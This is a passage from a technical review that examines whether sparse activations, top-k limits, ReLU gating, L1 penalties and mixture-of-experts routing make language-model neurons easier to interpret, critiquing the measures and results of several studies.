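One student neuron responds mainly to four teacher neurons with unrelated jobs. One fires on "own" and promotes body parts, another fires on "they" and promotes verbs, a third fires on "together" and promotes words such as "again", and the fourth fires on "upon" and promotes time expressions. The student's weights reflect such mixtures. The average of the weight vectors of a student neuron's teacher neurons, weighted in proportion to their mass, has a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's own weight vector, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

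The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing. Eight teacher neurons fire on every token, so when two of them often fire together, student neurons that encode one are partly attributed to the other. Teacher neurons that fire together much more often than chance do occupy more similar sets of student neurons than those that rarely fire together. The average distance between their distributions is 0.29 for the first group and 0.44 for the second, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

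If a layer needs 8,192 units with one meaning each but has only 1,024 neurons, each neuron must carry eight meanings on average, however few neurons fire at once. Sparsifying a finished model at its original width might spread each feature over fewer neurons and so bring 150 closer to eight, but it can't bring it to one unless the model drops features or merges neighbouring ones into a broader concept. The experiment doesn't show how far sparsifying would reduce the number, because the student wasn't trained to be sparse. A student with 1,024 neurons and a small k would be the useful comparison.

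Much of the evidence for interpretable sparse units comes from sparse autoencoders. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of the same layer, with as many units as the layer has neurons and the same limit of eight active units. For each neuron, they found the autoencoder unit with the most similar write vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder. Even when a layer's neurons are sparse and the autoencoder has the right size, its units often aren't the layer's neurons, so a good score for autoencoder units is little evidence of how the neurons would score.

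### Top-k on the residual stream

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied top-k to the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next, in Llama-style models with 8, 16 or 24 layers. Only 64 of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries stay non-zero. They left the last two layers without a limit because the models predicted text worse when those were sparse too. They introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training, which helped the models learn. Takahashi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the hidden state. They don't limit or measure the MLP neurons.

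They compared 24-layer models by token entropy, which is low when a unit's activation falls on few different words.

| Measure (lower is more selective) | Dense model | Top-k models |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, layers 0 to 5 | 9.3–9.5 | 6–7 |
| Token entropy, near the output | 8–9 | 6–7, rising in the last two layers |
| Semantic entropy | 4.3–4.4 | 3.0–3.7, rising in the last two layers |

In the dense model, token entropy drops sharply between layers 5 and 7 and then rises, so the gap is smaller in the middle of the network. The wider top-k model has the lowest values on both measures.

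A fall of this size could occur even if the words a unit fires on had no meaning in common. The average unit in the narrower model fires on a sixteenth of the text. If a unit fired on every occurrence of randomly chosen words that made up that share, its token entropy would be lower than that of a unit firing evenly on everything by log 16, which is 4 in base 2 and 2.8 with natural logarithms. The measured fall is roughly 2 to 3, though the paper doesn't state the base. The average unit in the wider model fires on one token in 32, so its lower entropy is also what chance would give.

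The version of semantic entropy that Takahashi and colleagues use measures how much the similarities between a unit's words vary, not how close the words are in meaning. For each unit, they select the words with high average activation and compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. They then sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, giving common words more weight, and take the entropy of that histogram. The entropy is low when the similarities are all alike, whether high or low. By the published formula, a unit that responds to "cat" and "mortgage" has the same entropy as one that responds to "cat" and "kitten", 1 bit, if the words are equally common. Units that respond to fewer words also tend to score lower, since fewer pairs fill fewer bins.

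The dense twin is also a weak baseline, because its residual stream has no privileged basis. Top-k gives the hidden state a privileged basis, and the entropies show that its coordinates become more selective than arbitrary ones. Testing whether top-k units are better than the interpretable parts of a dense model would require comparing them with its MLP neurons or with the units of an autoencoder trained on it. The abstract describes their interpretability as comparable to that of sparse autoencoders, but the paper reports no autoencoder scores.

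The dense twin is also a much better model. In the largest pair, with 24 layers and 2,048 entries, the dense model correctly answers 64.1 percent of the grade-school science questions in ARC-Easy. The top-k model answers 32.6 percent, and guessing would give about 25 percent. Validation perplexity, where lower is better, is 9.33 for the dense model and 11.63 for the top-k model. This gap of 0.22 in log loss is more than 20 times the typical gap between a SoLU model and its twin. Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracy differences in this pair as "just a few points", which is true for some of the benchmarks but not for ARC-Easy or for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which the dense model scores 37.5 percent and the top-k model 27.9 percent.

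Doubling the top-k model's width to 2,048 entries closes the perplexity gap with the 1,024-entry dense model (11.63 against 11.76), but the dense model still scores higher on ARC-Easy, 56.3 to 32.6. A model that does this poorly on school science questions may have more selective units simply because it represents less.

Comparing layers within the same top-k model avoids the quality problem. The entropies rise sharply in the last two layers, where the limit ends, so the limit itself, and not only the weaker model, makes the coordinates more selective. Together, the chance effect and the arbitrary basis of the dense state still make the entropies weak evidence that a unit has one meaning. Takahashi and colleagues offer better evidence by labelling a few units by hand, such as one for work, and turning them up to steer the model's text.

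### Varying width and sparsity separately in chess models

Chess gives a clearer test because anyone can check what a neuron ought to represent. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of chess games. The moves so far determine which piece stands on which square, so each position has 768 yes-or-no facts (12 kinds of piece times 64 squares), such as "a white knight is on f3".

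Their coverage score measures how well individual neurons track each fact. A neuron is treated as predicting a fact when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each fact, the researchers find the neuron and cut-off that give the highest F1 score, then average these scores across all facts. F1 is high only if the neuron detects most of the true cases with few false alarms. The reconstruction score uses every neuron whose predictions of a fact are correct at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers combine these predictions to fill in a whole board and compare it with the true one.

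These measures have an advantage over detection accuracy for comparing sparse and dense layers. Researchers pick the cut-off after the fact, so they can exclude a dense neuron's faint activations too, which removes most of the threshold artefact. However, coverage uses only the best neuron in the layer for each fact, so a wider layer has more chances to score well, and a layer can score well even if its other neurons are hard to interpret.

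Yang and colleagues first varied width without adding sparsity. Coverage rose with the size of the hidden layer, and rose faster when they widened only the MLP than when they also lengthened the residual vector. At a similar total parameter count, a model with 8,192 MLP neurons scored 0.53 and a model with 2,048 neurons plus an autoencoder scored 0.45.

They then varied sparsity, either by replacing GELU with ReLU or with top-k. Sparsity usually raised coverage, and it helped more in larger models, but the sparsest setting was not always best. This is the only experiment of the three that varies sparsity at several widths and measures interpretability each time. The larger gain in wider models is what one would expect if sparsity helps a layer use spare neurons. (They also tried an L1 penalty and dropped it because it barely reduced the number of active neurons, although Cetin and colleagues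 later got below 30 of 5,632 with one.)

In a second set of experiments, they compared designs with the same number of active parameters. The dense models have 4,096 neurons per layer.

| Design | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| GEGLU (gated, with a GELU gate) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
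| Switch Transformer (ordinary mixture of experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The first two rows are the closest these projects come to testing sparsity added for speed. They compare GELU with ReLU at the same width, which is the change engineers make for speed, and ReLU scored slightly lower on both measures at nearly the same loss. The result applies to models trained with ReLU from the start, not to converted ones. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, so a difference of 0.04 could be noise. They also don't explain why ReLU looks worse here when sparsity usually helped in the earlier experiments, where some of the gains came from top-k. The table provides no evidence that an ordinary ReLU layer is easier to interpret than a GELU layer.

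SoLU scores below GELU on both measures too, although blinded raters preferred SoLU neurons by a wide margin in models with up to 40 layers. The raters saw only strong activations and judged whether these shared any theme, while coverage is based on particular facts that the researchers listed in advance. Either could be a reasonable sense of "interpretable".

### MoE-X and sparse experts

The two designs at the bottom of the table are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to two of eight small MLPs, called experts. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the same as one wide MLP in which all the neurons of the unused experts are zero. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, so the layer has 16,384, four times as many as the dense models, but it computes only 4,096 on any token. This avoids the extra arithmetic that made the wide Sparse Transformer slow.

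Even the Switch Transformer, which was built for efficiency, scores well above the dense GELU model. But Monet and PEER, which divide the layer much more finely, score below the dense model on both measures, even though Monet was designed to give each expert a single meaning. So width and sparsity together don't guarantee a better score. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the indexing scheme that Monet and PEER use to select experts, which ties the experts' scores together and keeps them from specialising independently.

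MoE-X changes the Switch design by using ReLU inside the experts and routing inputs to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert's activations would cancel the computational savings of routing, so the router estimates how many neurons will be active. For each expert, it takes the mean and variance of the read weights over the neurons, treats the weights as normally distributed, and uses the input x to estimate what share of the pre-activations will be positive. It picks the two experts with the smallest share. In tests, the router's score had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the true number of active neurons. Because the estimate depends on the experts' own weights, training also pushes those weights towards sparser activations.

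Yang and colleagues tested ReLU experts and a sparsity-aware router separately. With GELU experts, about 4,091 neurons are active per token. With ReLU experts, about 313 are active under an ordinary router and about 166 under the sparsity-aware router.

| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
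| ReLU | Sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Making the experts about 25 times sparser did not change coverage. The best detector for each fact got no better, which suggests that most of the gain in coverage over the dense model comes from having more neurons or from routing. Reconstruction rose by about 0.1, almost entirely because of ReLU. This is probably because reconstruction also uses neurons that detect only some cases of a fact but are almost never wrong, and ReLU seems to produce more of these.

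Training history matters nearly as much. MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model. When the researchers trained it from scratch, it scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, while a dense model that simply trained for longer scored 0.377 and 0.674. MoE-X had therefore lost its advantage on reconstruction, which the researchers attribute to undertraining, since each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens. They also found that coverage kept rising after the loss had levelled off, so comparisons of sparse and dense models have to match the length of training. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues suggested that adding sparsity from the start should work better than converting a finished model. Here the converted model did better, though the conversion also added neurons, which relufication doesn't.

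Yang and colleagues trained models of two sizes on ordinary text and measured detection accuracy on 1,000 random neurons per model. They tested each neuron on 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. They report that the small MoE-X model matches the accuracy of a sparse autoencoder trained on the small GPT-2 model, and that the medium MoE-X model surpasses it. They plot these accuracies but don't list the values.

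The comparison with GPT-2 is biased towards MoE-X in some respects. The small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token against GPT-2's 124 million, and sampling evenly across the activation range penalises the faint activations of GPT-2's GELU neurons. MoE-X does have an advantage over the autoencoder, because its units are part of the model's own computation. Inserting the autoencoder into GPT-2 raised its perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6, while the small MoE-X reached 19.4.

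### Sparsity, width or the measure

Width helps even without sparsity, in the chess models and more modestly in the models trained on children's stories. Adding sparsity to an already wide layer improves detection accuracy much more. In the chess models it usually raised coverage too, though switching the experts from GELU to ReLU clearly improved only reconstruction. Evidence for sparsity at ordinary width comes only from the chess models, where earlier experiments found smaller gains in smaller models and directly swapping GELU for ReLU produced none. These results best fit a combined effect, in which sparsity encourages a layer to put each feature on one neuron and width provides the neurons to do so.

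Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ran a larger test of routing in *The Expert Strikes Back*, comparing 12 existing language models, some dense and some mixtures of experts built for efficiency. They trained small classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or LaTeX commands, from the activations of k neurons. When k was 1, classifiers using expert neurons were often nearly perfect, while those using neurons from dense models did poorly. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B. Herbst and colleagues conclude from this pair that sparse routing, not total size, is the main cause of the difference.

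Their procedure makes the experts look better than they are, though. For each concept, they report the best expert in the whole model, and a mixture of experts offers many more candidates than a dense model. They also test an expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it, so the router has already done part of the classification. If the router sent one expert mostly nouns, so that 95 percent of its test tokens were nouns, a classifier that always answered "noun" would have an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) finds the same gap at k = 1 with the same kind of classifier.

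Small models show the same trend. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that features share neurons less when a smaller fraction of the experts is active. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size in large models is uncertain. The finding also concerns whole blocks of neurons, not single neurons in a layer of fixed width.

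The remaining gap depends partly on how each measure treats a dense neuron's faint activations. The detection scores for the Sparse Transformer count them against the neuron, and the entropies reward rare firing whether or not it has a meaning. The chess scores let the researchers discard faint activations, and on those scores the gains from sparsity are mixed. The gap can close when the measure doesn't use descriptions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at how few units could account for a language model's behaviour and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder units. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

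## Models made sparse for speed: what their neurons have been seen to do

The most direct test of whether sparsity added for speed makes neurons more interpretable would be to make a dense model sparse with one of the speed methods and score the neurons of both models in the same way. A single narrow search of arXiv in October 2026, for explanation scores of relufied models against their dense originals, found no such study, but it may have missed one.

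The closest studies found are of models that researchers made sparse in order to interpret them. One is Korznikov and colleagues' study of a top-k model. Another is *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which applies OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method to every neuron of a single model, because scoring more models would have taken too much time and money. Its subtitle, "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", suggests that interpretability can increase without an increase in sparsity.

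Models for a direct test are already public. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), Zhang, Song and colleagues trained and released four language models of about 1 billion parameters, using ReLU, ReGLU, SwiGLU and ReLU², which squares the output of ReLU. All four have the same size and training recipe. The ReGLU model performs about as well as the SwiGLU model, so the SwiGLU model would be a good dense model to compare it with.

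### Where the claim in speed papers comes from

*Sparsing Law* and the paper by Szatkowski and colleagues both mention interpretability as a benefit, but neither tests it. To support the claim, Szatkowski and colleagues mostly cite work on sparse autoencoders, such as *Towards Monosemanticity*, but they also cite a 2021 paper that treats the feed-forward layers of ordinary transformers as key–value memories.

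*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier paper on sparsity in transformers, credits sparsity with improving efficiency, robustness to corrupted inputs and the calibration of a model's confidence, but does not list interpretability as a benefit. Cetin and colleagues call sparsity an "interpretable lens on model behavior", but they mean that the number of active neurons varies from token to token in a way that makes sense. That number can be informative even if no neuron has a clear meaning.

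### Sparsity that appears without a penalty

Models with ReLU become sparse during ordinary training. Li and colleagues tracked this in T5-Base, a Google language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP. At the start of training, about half of the neurons are active on a token, because random weights give positive and negative pre-activations equally often. By the end, an average of 2.7 percent (about 83 neurons) are active, with layers ranging from 1.1 to 12 percent. Larger models are sparser. Widening the layer lowers the share of neurons that are active but raises the number of active neurons.

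A layer's average firing rate can be low even if a few neurons always fire and the rest are dead, so Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired on 409,600 tokens of web text. A few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, while 93.5 percent of neurons fired on fewer than 10 percent of tokens. None was dead, and the least active neuron fired on about 0.001 percent of tokens, or roughly four. The other layers looked similar.

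These neurons fire less often than those of a dense model, but most still fire more often than interpretability research would consider rare. In the same layer, 99 percent of neurons fire on more than 1 percent of tokens, whereas the average neuron in the top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues fires on 0.1 percent. A neuron with an independent 5 percent chance of firing on each token would fire at least once in about four out of five 32-token texts, leaving few texts where it does not fire for a detection test.

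Li and colleagues also investigated the source of the sparsity, and their results weaken the idea that rare firing is a sign that a neuron means something. They trained vision transformers, which classify images, on data with some or all of its structure removed. With random labels, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer were active. Those images were real, so neurons could still have responded to edges or objects. But sparsity also emerged when random pixels replaced the images, and when the models were trained on an endless supply of random images with random labels, which contain no visual concepts.

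They tentatively attribute the sparsity to the training process. In a simplified model, they show that the first gradient steps push activations down. Training might then make neurons fire rarely whether or not the data contain concepts for them to represent, though this doesn't imply that a language model's rarely active neurons are meaningless.

### Cutting off weak activations in a finished model

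Thresholding leaves all the weights as they were, so any gain in interpretability has to come from removing weak activations. (Neurons in later layers may also respond slightly differently, because the thresholded layers below pass on a slightly different residual vector.)

How much a cut-off can remove depends on how many weak activations the model can do without. *ReLU² Wins* measures this in LLaMA-2 7B, a dense model with SwiGLU layers. For each token, the researchers compute the length of the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and drop the neurons for which this length is below a threshold ε. They measure the damage as

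error = ‖sum of the dropped contributions‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

Dropping 70 percent of the neurons on each token gives an error of about 0.2 and lowers benchmark performance by about 1 percent. Dropping more neurons lowers performance quickly, by more than 5 percent when 95 percent are dropped.

At 70 percent sparsity, the average neuron still counts as active on 30 percent of tokens, so it does not fire rarely. The hypothetical neuron in section 3 fired strongly on 0.5 percent of tokens and faintly on another 30 percent. A cut-off mild enough to preserve performance could leave most of those faint activations in place. Interpretability studies use much stricter cut-offs. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept about 50 neurons per token, and in Gemma 3 4B those neurons alone reconstructed the layer's output very badly. The cut-offs that would make neurons easy to describe are therefore probably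 stricter than engineers can use without harming the model.

The safe cut-off also depends on the task. Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity in several model families, including LLaDA-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B but generates text by filling in the whole text over several passes. Its critical sparsity for MLP neurons is 83 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to.

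| Task for LLaDA-8B | Highest sparsity that keeps 99% of accuracy |
|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 83% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 81% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 71% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 51% |

Activations that the model can do without on one task therefore seem to matter on another. If someone thresholds a model at 80 percent, finds its neurons easier to describe, and checks that it still answers PIQA questions, the descriptions could still leave out activations that the model needs for WinoGrande. Some of the variation between tasks may be noise, since a 1 percent drop is small, but a spread of more than 30 points is hard to explain by noise alone.

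Szatkowski and colleagues find that larger models tolerate more sparsity, as do instruction-tuned versions of the larger models. They suggest that the "long tail" of neurons that contribute little on a given token grows with model size. If so, thresholding might help descriptions more in large models. Their experiments measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the remaining activations are easier to describe.

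Speedups can also come from zeros outside the neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, the most practical method is to threshold the vector that enters a layer, because computing every gate first takes a third of the layer's arithmetic. This sets coordinates of the residual vector to zero, so every neuron may still be active. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, place a trainable threshold before every linear projection in a small model and cut its multiply-and-add operations by up to 76 percent. A model's overall sparsity can therefore be a poor measure of how often its MLP neurons fire.

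### Retraining with a different gate

Relufication continues training after swapping the activation function, so it could change what neurons respond to, but the pre-activations that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured were stable and showed no sign of this. TurboSparse, a 2024 method that Richter and colleagues describe, changes the neurons more. It applies ReLU to both factors of a gated neuron, making the activation ReLU(g) · ReLU(u), and then continues pretraining until the model recovers most of its performance. Parts of the MLP become more than 90 percent sparse.

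This change could make neurons easier to describe, regardless of how rarely they fire. The two factors in a SwiGLU neuron can have four combinations of signs, and each combination can have its own meaning. With two ReLUs, the neuron is active only when both factors are positive, which leaves one combination to describe.

However, the combination that survives may not be the easiest to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze describe an "again" neuron whose clearest combination had two negative factors, which TurboSparse would set to zero. Scoring a model's neurons before and after such a conversion would show whether the average neuron becomes more or less interpretable.

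### Training with an L1 penalty from the start

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, produced far sparser MLPs than thresholding allows by pretraining gated ReLU models with an L1 penalty. They tried eight penalty coefficients from zero to 10⁻⁴ on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 10⁻⁴, less than one neuron per layer is active per token on average. They recommend a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

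The table compares this setting with dense and less sparse versions of the same model, each trained on about 30 billion tokens. Lower cross-entropy means better text prediction, and speed is relative to the ReLU model without a penalty.

| Training | Mean task accuracy | Cross-entropy | Active neurons, of 5,632 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU gate, no penalty | 47.1% | 2.240 | 5,632 | −0.5% |
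| ReLU gate, no penalty | 46.4% | 2.255 | 911 | baseline |
| ReLU gate, recommended penalty | 46.2% | 2.297 | 29 | +17.9% |
| The same, reviving dead neurons | 46.6% | 2.298 | 29 | +19.1% |
| ReLU gate, strong penalty introduced late | 45.9% | 2.293 | 108 | +1.9% |

(The paper describes the second row as "more than 20% sparsity", but 911 active neurons out of 5,632 means that 84 percent are inactive.)

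The recommended penalty barely changes accuracy. The paper's text also reports essentially no drop up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, but an appendix table gives an accuracy of 44.8 percent at that strength, 1.5 points below the model without a penalty. The strongest penalty that can be used without a clear loss of accuracy is therefore close to the recommended setting, at least for this model. With the same coefficient, larger models had fewer active neurons, with the average falling from 39 in a model of 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one of 2 billion.

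With 29 neurons active per token, the average firing rate is 0.5 percent, low enough that a neuron could plausibly stand for one fairly specific thing. But that average includes dead neurons, which make up more than 30 percent of the layer with the recommended penalty. They die early, after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps. The remaining neurons, fewer than about 3,900, each fire on about 0.75 percent of tokens on average.

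Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it never fires during one training step, which covers just over a million tokens. A neuron that responds to something found once in 10 million tokens would usually count as dead, even if it had a clear meaning. But most of the dead neurons probably do nothing, since reviving them left the model's loss unchanged.

To revive dead neurons, the researchers mix 10 percent new random noise into the gate weights of any neuron whose gate was negative on every token in a training step. This almost eliminates dead neurons. The number of active neurons per token stays at 29, so the same amount of firing is spread over about 1.4 times as many neurons.

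This may be the most promising of the speed models for interpretability. The toy models of superposition suggest that features share neurons when neurons are scarce, and an L1 penalty that kills a third of the layer makes them scarcer. Reviving the dead neurons restores the lost width without adding any arithmetic. The unchanged loss is consistent with the revived neurons taking over some of the meanings of neurons that had several, but also with their duplicating neurons that were already active.

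The last row of the table gives results for a model whose sparsity penalty began later in training. The researchers trained it for 5,000 steps without a penalty and raised the penalty over the next 5,000, partly to imitate methods that sparsify a finished model. Although the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one, 108 neurons stayed active, nearly four times as many as when the penalty applied from the start. The number of active neurons also rose as training went on, and an even stronger penalty made training unstable.

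A network that first learns to use many neurons thus seems hard to make sparse later. Jermyn and colleagues suspected something similar in toy networks, where monosemantic and polysemantic solutions appeared to be separate outcomes that training does not easily move between. Alternatively, the network may have lowered the strong penalty partly by rescaling its weights instead of turning neurons off. Cetin and colleagues used weight decay, which limits this, but they don't report how large the activations were.

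### How many neurons fire on which token

Cetin and colleagues ran about a million tokens through their recommended model and counted the active neurons for each token. The first two layers have the fewest active neurons, and the number peaks around layer 6 of 28, compared with around layer 13 in the model without a penalty. They connect the peak to earlier work that places much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval in the early-middle layers.

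The tokens that activate the fewest neurons are mostly fragments of web links, such as "doi", "nlm", "gov" and "nih", or the first part of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The text after them is easy to predict. The tokens that activate the most neurons include "loud", "enduring", "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde", which give information about the subject of the text. The first few tokens of a text also activate many more neurons than later ones, which Cetin and colleagues attribute to the lack of earlier context.

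These patterns are plausible, and they make the sparse model easier to study in one respect. Counting active neurons requires a cut-off in a SwiGLU model but not in the sparse model, where the count seems to track how much processing the layer has to do.

The counts don't show what any neuron means, however. Randomly renumbering the neurons for every token would leave the counts unchanged, although no neuron would then respond to anything consistently. A layer in which every neuron took part in many features could also use more neurons on "formaldehyde" than on "doi".

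Methods for scoring neurons often cut text into short excerpts, sometimes of 64 tokens or fewer. If a researcher runs the model on each excerpt separately, a large share of the activations will come from the first few positions, where many neurons fire for lack of context. Descriptions based on these excerpts could make the neurons seem less interpretable than they are.

### The same neurons on the next token

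Zhang, Song and colleagues found that ReLU and ReLU² models tend to activate similar neurons on consecutive tokens, more than SwiGLU or ReGLU models do. When a model is too big for a device's fast memory, the program has to load the active neurons' weights from slower storage for each token, but it can skip those it loaded for the previous token. If 10 percent of the neurons are active and a fifth of those were also active on the previous token, the program loads 8 percent of the weights instead of all. *ReLU² Wins* estimates that its ReLU² model would load 92 percent less weight data, based on the model's measured sparsity and reuse. Cetin and colleagues also rely on active neurons overlapping within a text to keep those neurons' weights in the processor's cache.

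A high reuse rate could mean that some neurons respond to lasting properties of a text, such as its language, its topic or whether it is computer code. Such neurons would fire for many tokens in a row and might be easy to describe. A neuron that fires only on the word "sherry" would add almost nothing to reuse, because the word rarely appears twice in a row.

But reuse also arises when some neurons simply fire a lot. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons that fire independently of one another and of the previous token. If every neuron fires on 7.25 percent of tokens, then 7.25 percent of the active neurons will also have been active on the previous token. Now let 50 of them fire on half of all tokens and the other 950 on 5 percent. The average number of active neurons is the same, 72.5, but the expected overlap between two tokens is

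(50 × 0.5² + 950 × 0.05²) / 72.5 = 14.9 / 72.5 ≈ 21 percent

In this example, a fifth of the active set is reused even though no neuron follows a topic. Firing rates in T5's first layer are similarly distributed, with a few neurons active half of the time and most active on fewer than one token in ten. Concluding that neurons follow lasting properties of the text would require comparing the measured reuse with the reuse expected from each neuron's own firing rate.

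A model can also run faster when the same groups of neurons fire together, because the program can store their weights side by side and read them together. ReLU and ReLU² models have a clearer split than the others between pairs of neurons that often fire together and pairs that rarely do. A group could be neurons with related meanings, such as several for legal vocabulary, or it could equally be a single feature spread over several neurons. Spreading a feature this way makes individual neurons harder to interpret but is just as good for speed.

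### Single neurons as experts

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces the MLP with a very large set of neurons, only a few of which are active on each token. The design is meant to be both fast and interpretable, and it resembles a mixture of experts with one neuron per expert.

Widening a ReLU layer adds arithmetic, which Schug's layer avoids by sharing gates among neurons. Under the paper's scaling rule, a layer in a model of about 4 billion parameters has 16 groups, called channels, of 10,000 neurons each. The layer compresses the residual vector to 128 numbers and uses them to compute two lists of 100 scores for each channel. Each neuron's score is determined by a different pair of entries, one from each list, so the layer can rank all 10,000 neurons in a channel using only 200 scores.

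The 8 neurons with the highest scores in each channel become active, which makes at most 128 out of 160,000, or 0.08 percent. An active neuron reads the residual vector x, multiplies the result by its score gᵢ, and writes to the residual stream:

output = Σ gᵢ · (rᵢ · x) · wᵢ, summed over the active neurons

Here rᵢ is the neuron's read direction and wᵢ its write direction. The neuron itself has no ReLU or other activation function. Adding one made the model worse. At the highest compute budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters had a test perplexity of 18.2 without one and between 20.6 and 21.1 with one.

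Schug compared the layer with four alternatives: ordinary MLPs, SwiGLU layers, a mixture of large experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. All were trained with the same number of operations, at each of four budgets between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸. Schug reports in the abstract that the new layer improves perplexity across the budgets, but describes it more cautiously in the results section as competitive at all of them. In both places, Schug reports that designs with more parameters per operation did better. Schug acknowledges that equal operation counts don't mean equal training time, because current chips handle dense computations much more efficiently.

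### What nearest neighbours reveal

Once the scores of the active neurons are fixed, this layer is a linear map from x to the output, which is useful for interpretability. Schug calls this map a feedforward circuit and identifies it by its vector of scores, which has a zero for every inactive neuron. Two tokens with similar score vectors pass through similar circuits.

To see whether similar circuits do related things, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. He collected the score vector of every token in stories the model had not seen. Then, for each word in a new passage about a big dog named Max who wore a red collar every day, he found the ten stored tokens whose score vectors in the second-to-last layer were closest by cosine distance.

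| Word in the new passage | Words with the most similar circuits, nearest first |
|---|---|
| dog | dog (four times), bunny, kitten, cat, kitten, mouse, robot |
| red | red (four times), purple, big (five times) |
| collar | dress, shirt, doors, wheel, shield, swing, label, zipper, fur, ball |
| wore | of, could, do, looks, of, of, had, wear, "s", of |

The neighbours of "dog" are nearly all animals, and those of "collar" are objects, including two or three that can be worn. Schug points out that the neighbours of "wore" are distant and seem unrelated. He also plotted the score vectors of the 100 most common tokens in two dimensions. Punctuation marks form their own clusters, the forms of "to be" are grouped together, and characters' names are close to pronouns.

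Some of the matches are less informative than they look. The word "big" in the new passage has four neighbours at a distance of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is zero apart from rounding error. All four come from the phrase "time, there was a big", and the new passage very probably opens the same way. A model that processes text from left to right produces identical activations for identical openings, so these matches would occur in any such model, whatever its neurons represent.

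The other matches show that the active sets are meaningful as a whole, but not that sparsity made them so. The scores come from a linear projection of the residual vector, so tokens with similar residual vectors tend to get similar sets of active neurons. Dense models probably also have similar residual vectors for "dog" and "kitten". Schug doesn't report how well the same search works on a dense model's activations, a comparison that would show whether the sparse sets add anything.

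A code that uses a different pair of neurons for each feature would also pass this test, because similar tokens share features and therefore active neurons. Schug does not score individual neurons for interpretability, and the layer's design may make it harder for a neuron to have a single meaning. A neuron's score depends on two entries that it shares with other neurons in its channel. A high entry raises the score of every neuron that uses it, and Schug finds that neurons with a shared entry tend to fire together. Yang and colleagues suspected that this kind of indexing scheme was why PEER's neurons tracked chess positions worse than those of a dense model. Schug's layer changes other parts of PEER but keeps the scheme.

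Few neurons in the small model are dead. In each layer, between 97 and 99 percent fired at least once on 128 stories. Firing rates differ widely across neurons, with a Gini coefficient of 0.58, where 0 means that every neuron fires equally often and values near 1 mean that a few neurons do nearly all the firing.

### Swapping active sets

Schug also tested whether the active sets affect what the model predicts. He took common facts from the stories, such as "The turtle was slow", and gave the model the first three words. He then replaced the scores in a layer with the ones that the model had computed for a different noun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The measure is

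effect = (m_patched − m_clean) / (m_other − m_clean)

where m is the model's preference for the first adjective over the second, as a difference in logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities). For example, suppose the model prefers "slow" by 4 points after "The turtle was", and prefers the other adjective by 2 points after the other noun. If swapping the scores reduces the preference for "slow" to 2.5, the effect is (2.5 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.25. An effect of 0 means that the swap made no difference, and 1 means that it had the same effect as changing the noun itself.

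Schug describes the effects as moderate. Swapping the scores at the noun had a larger effect than swapping them at "was", the word just before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun. Among single layers, the second had the largest effect, but swapping all four layers together had a much larger one. Schug suggests that the rest of the information may be in other parts of the model, such as the embeddings. The swap also leaves x unchanged, so the layer still receives information about the turtle while using the circuit for the other noun.

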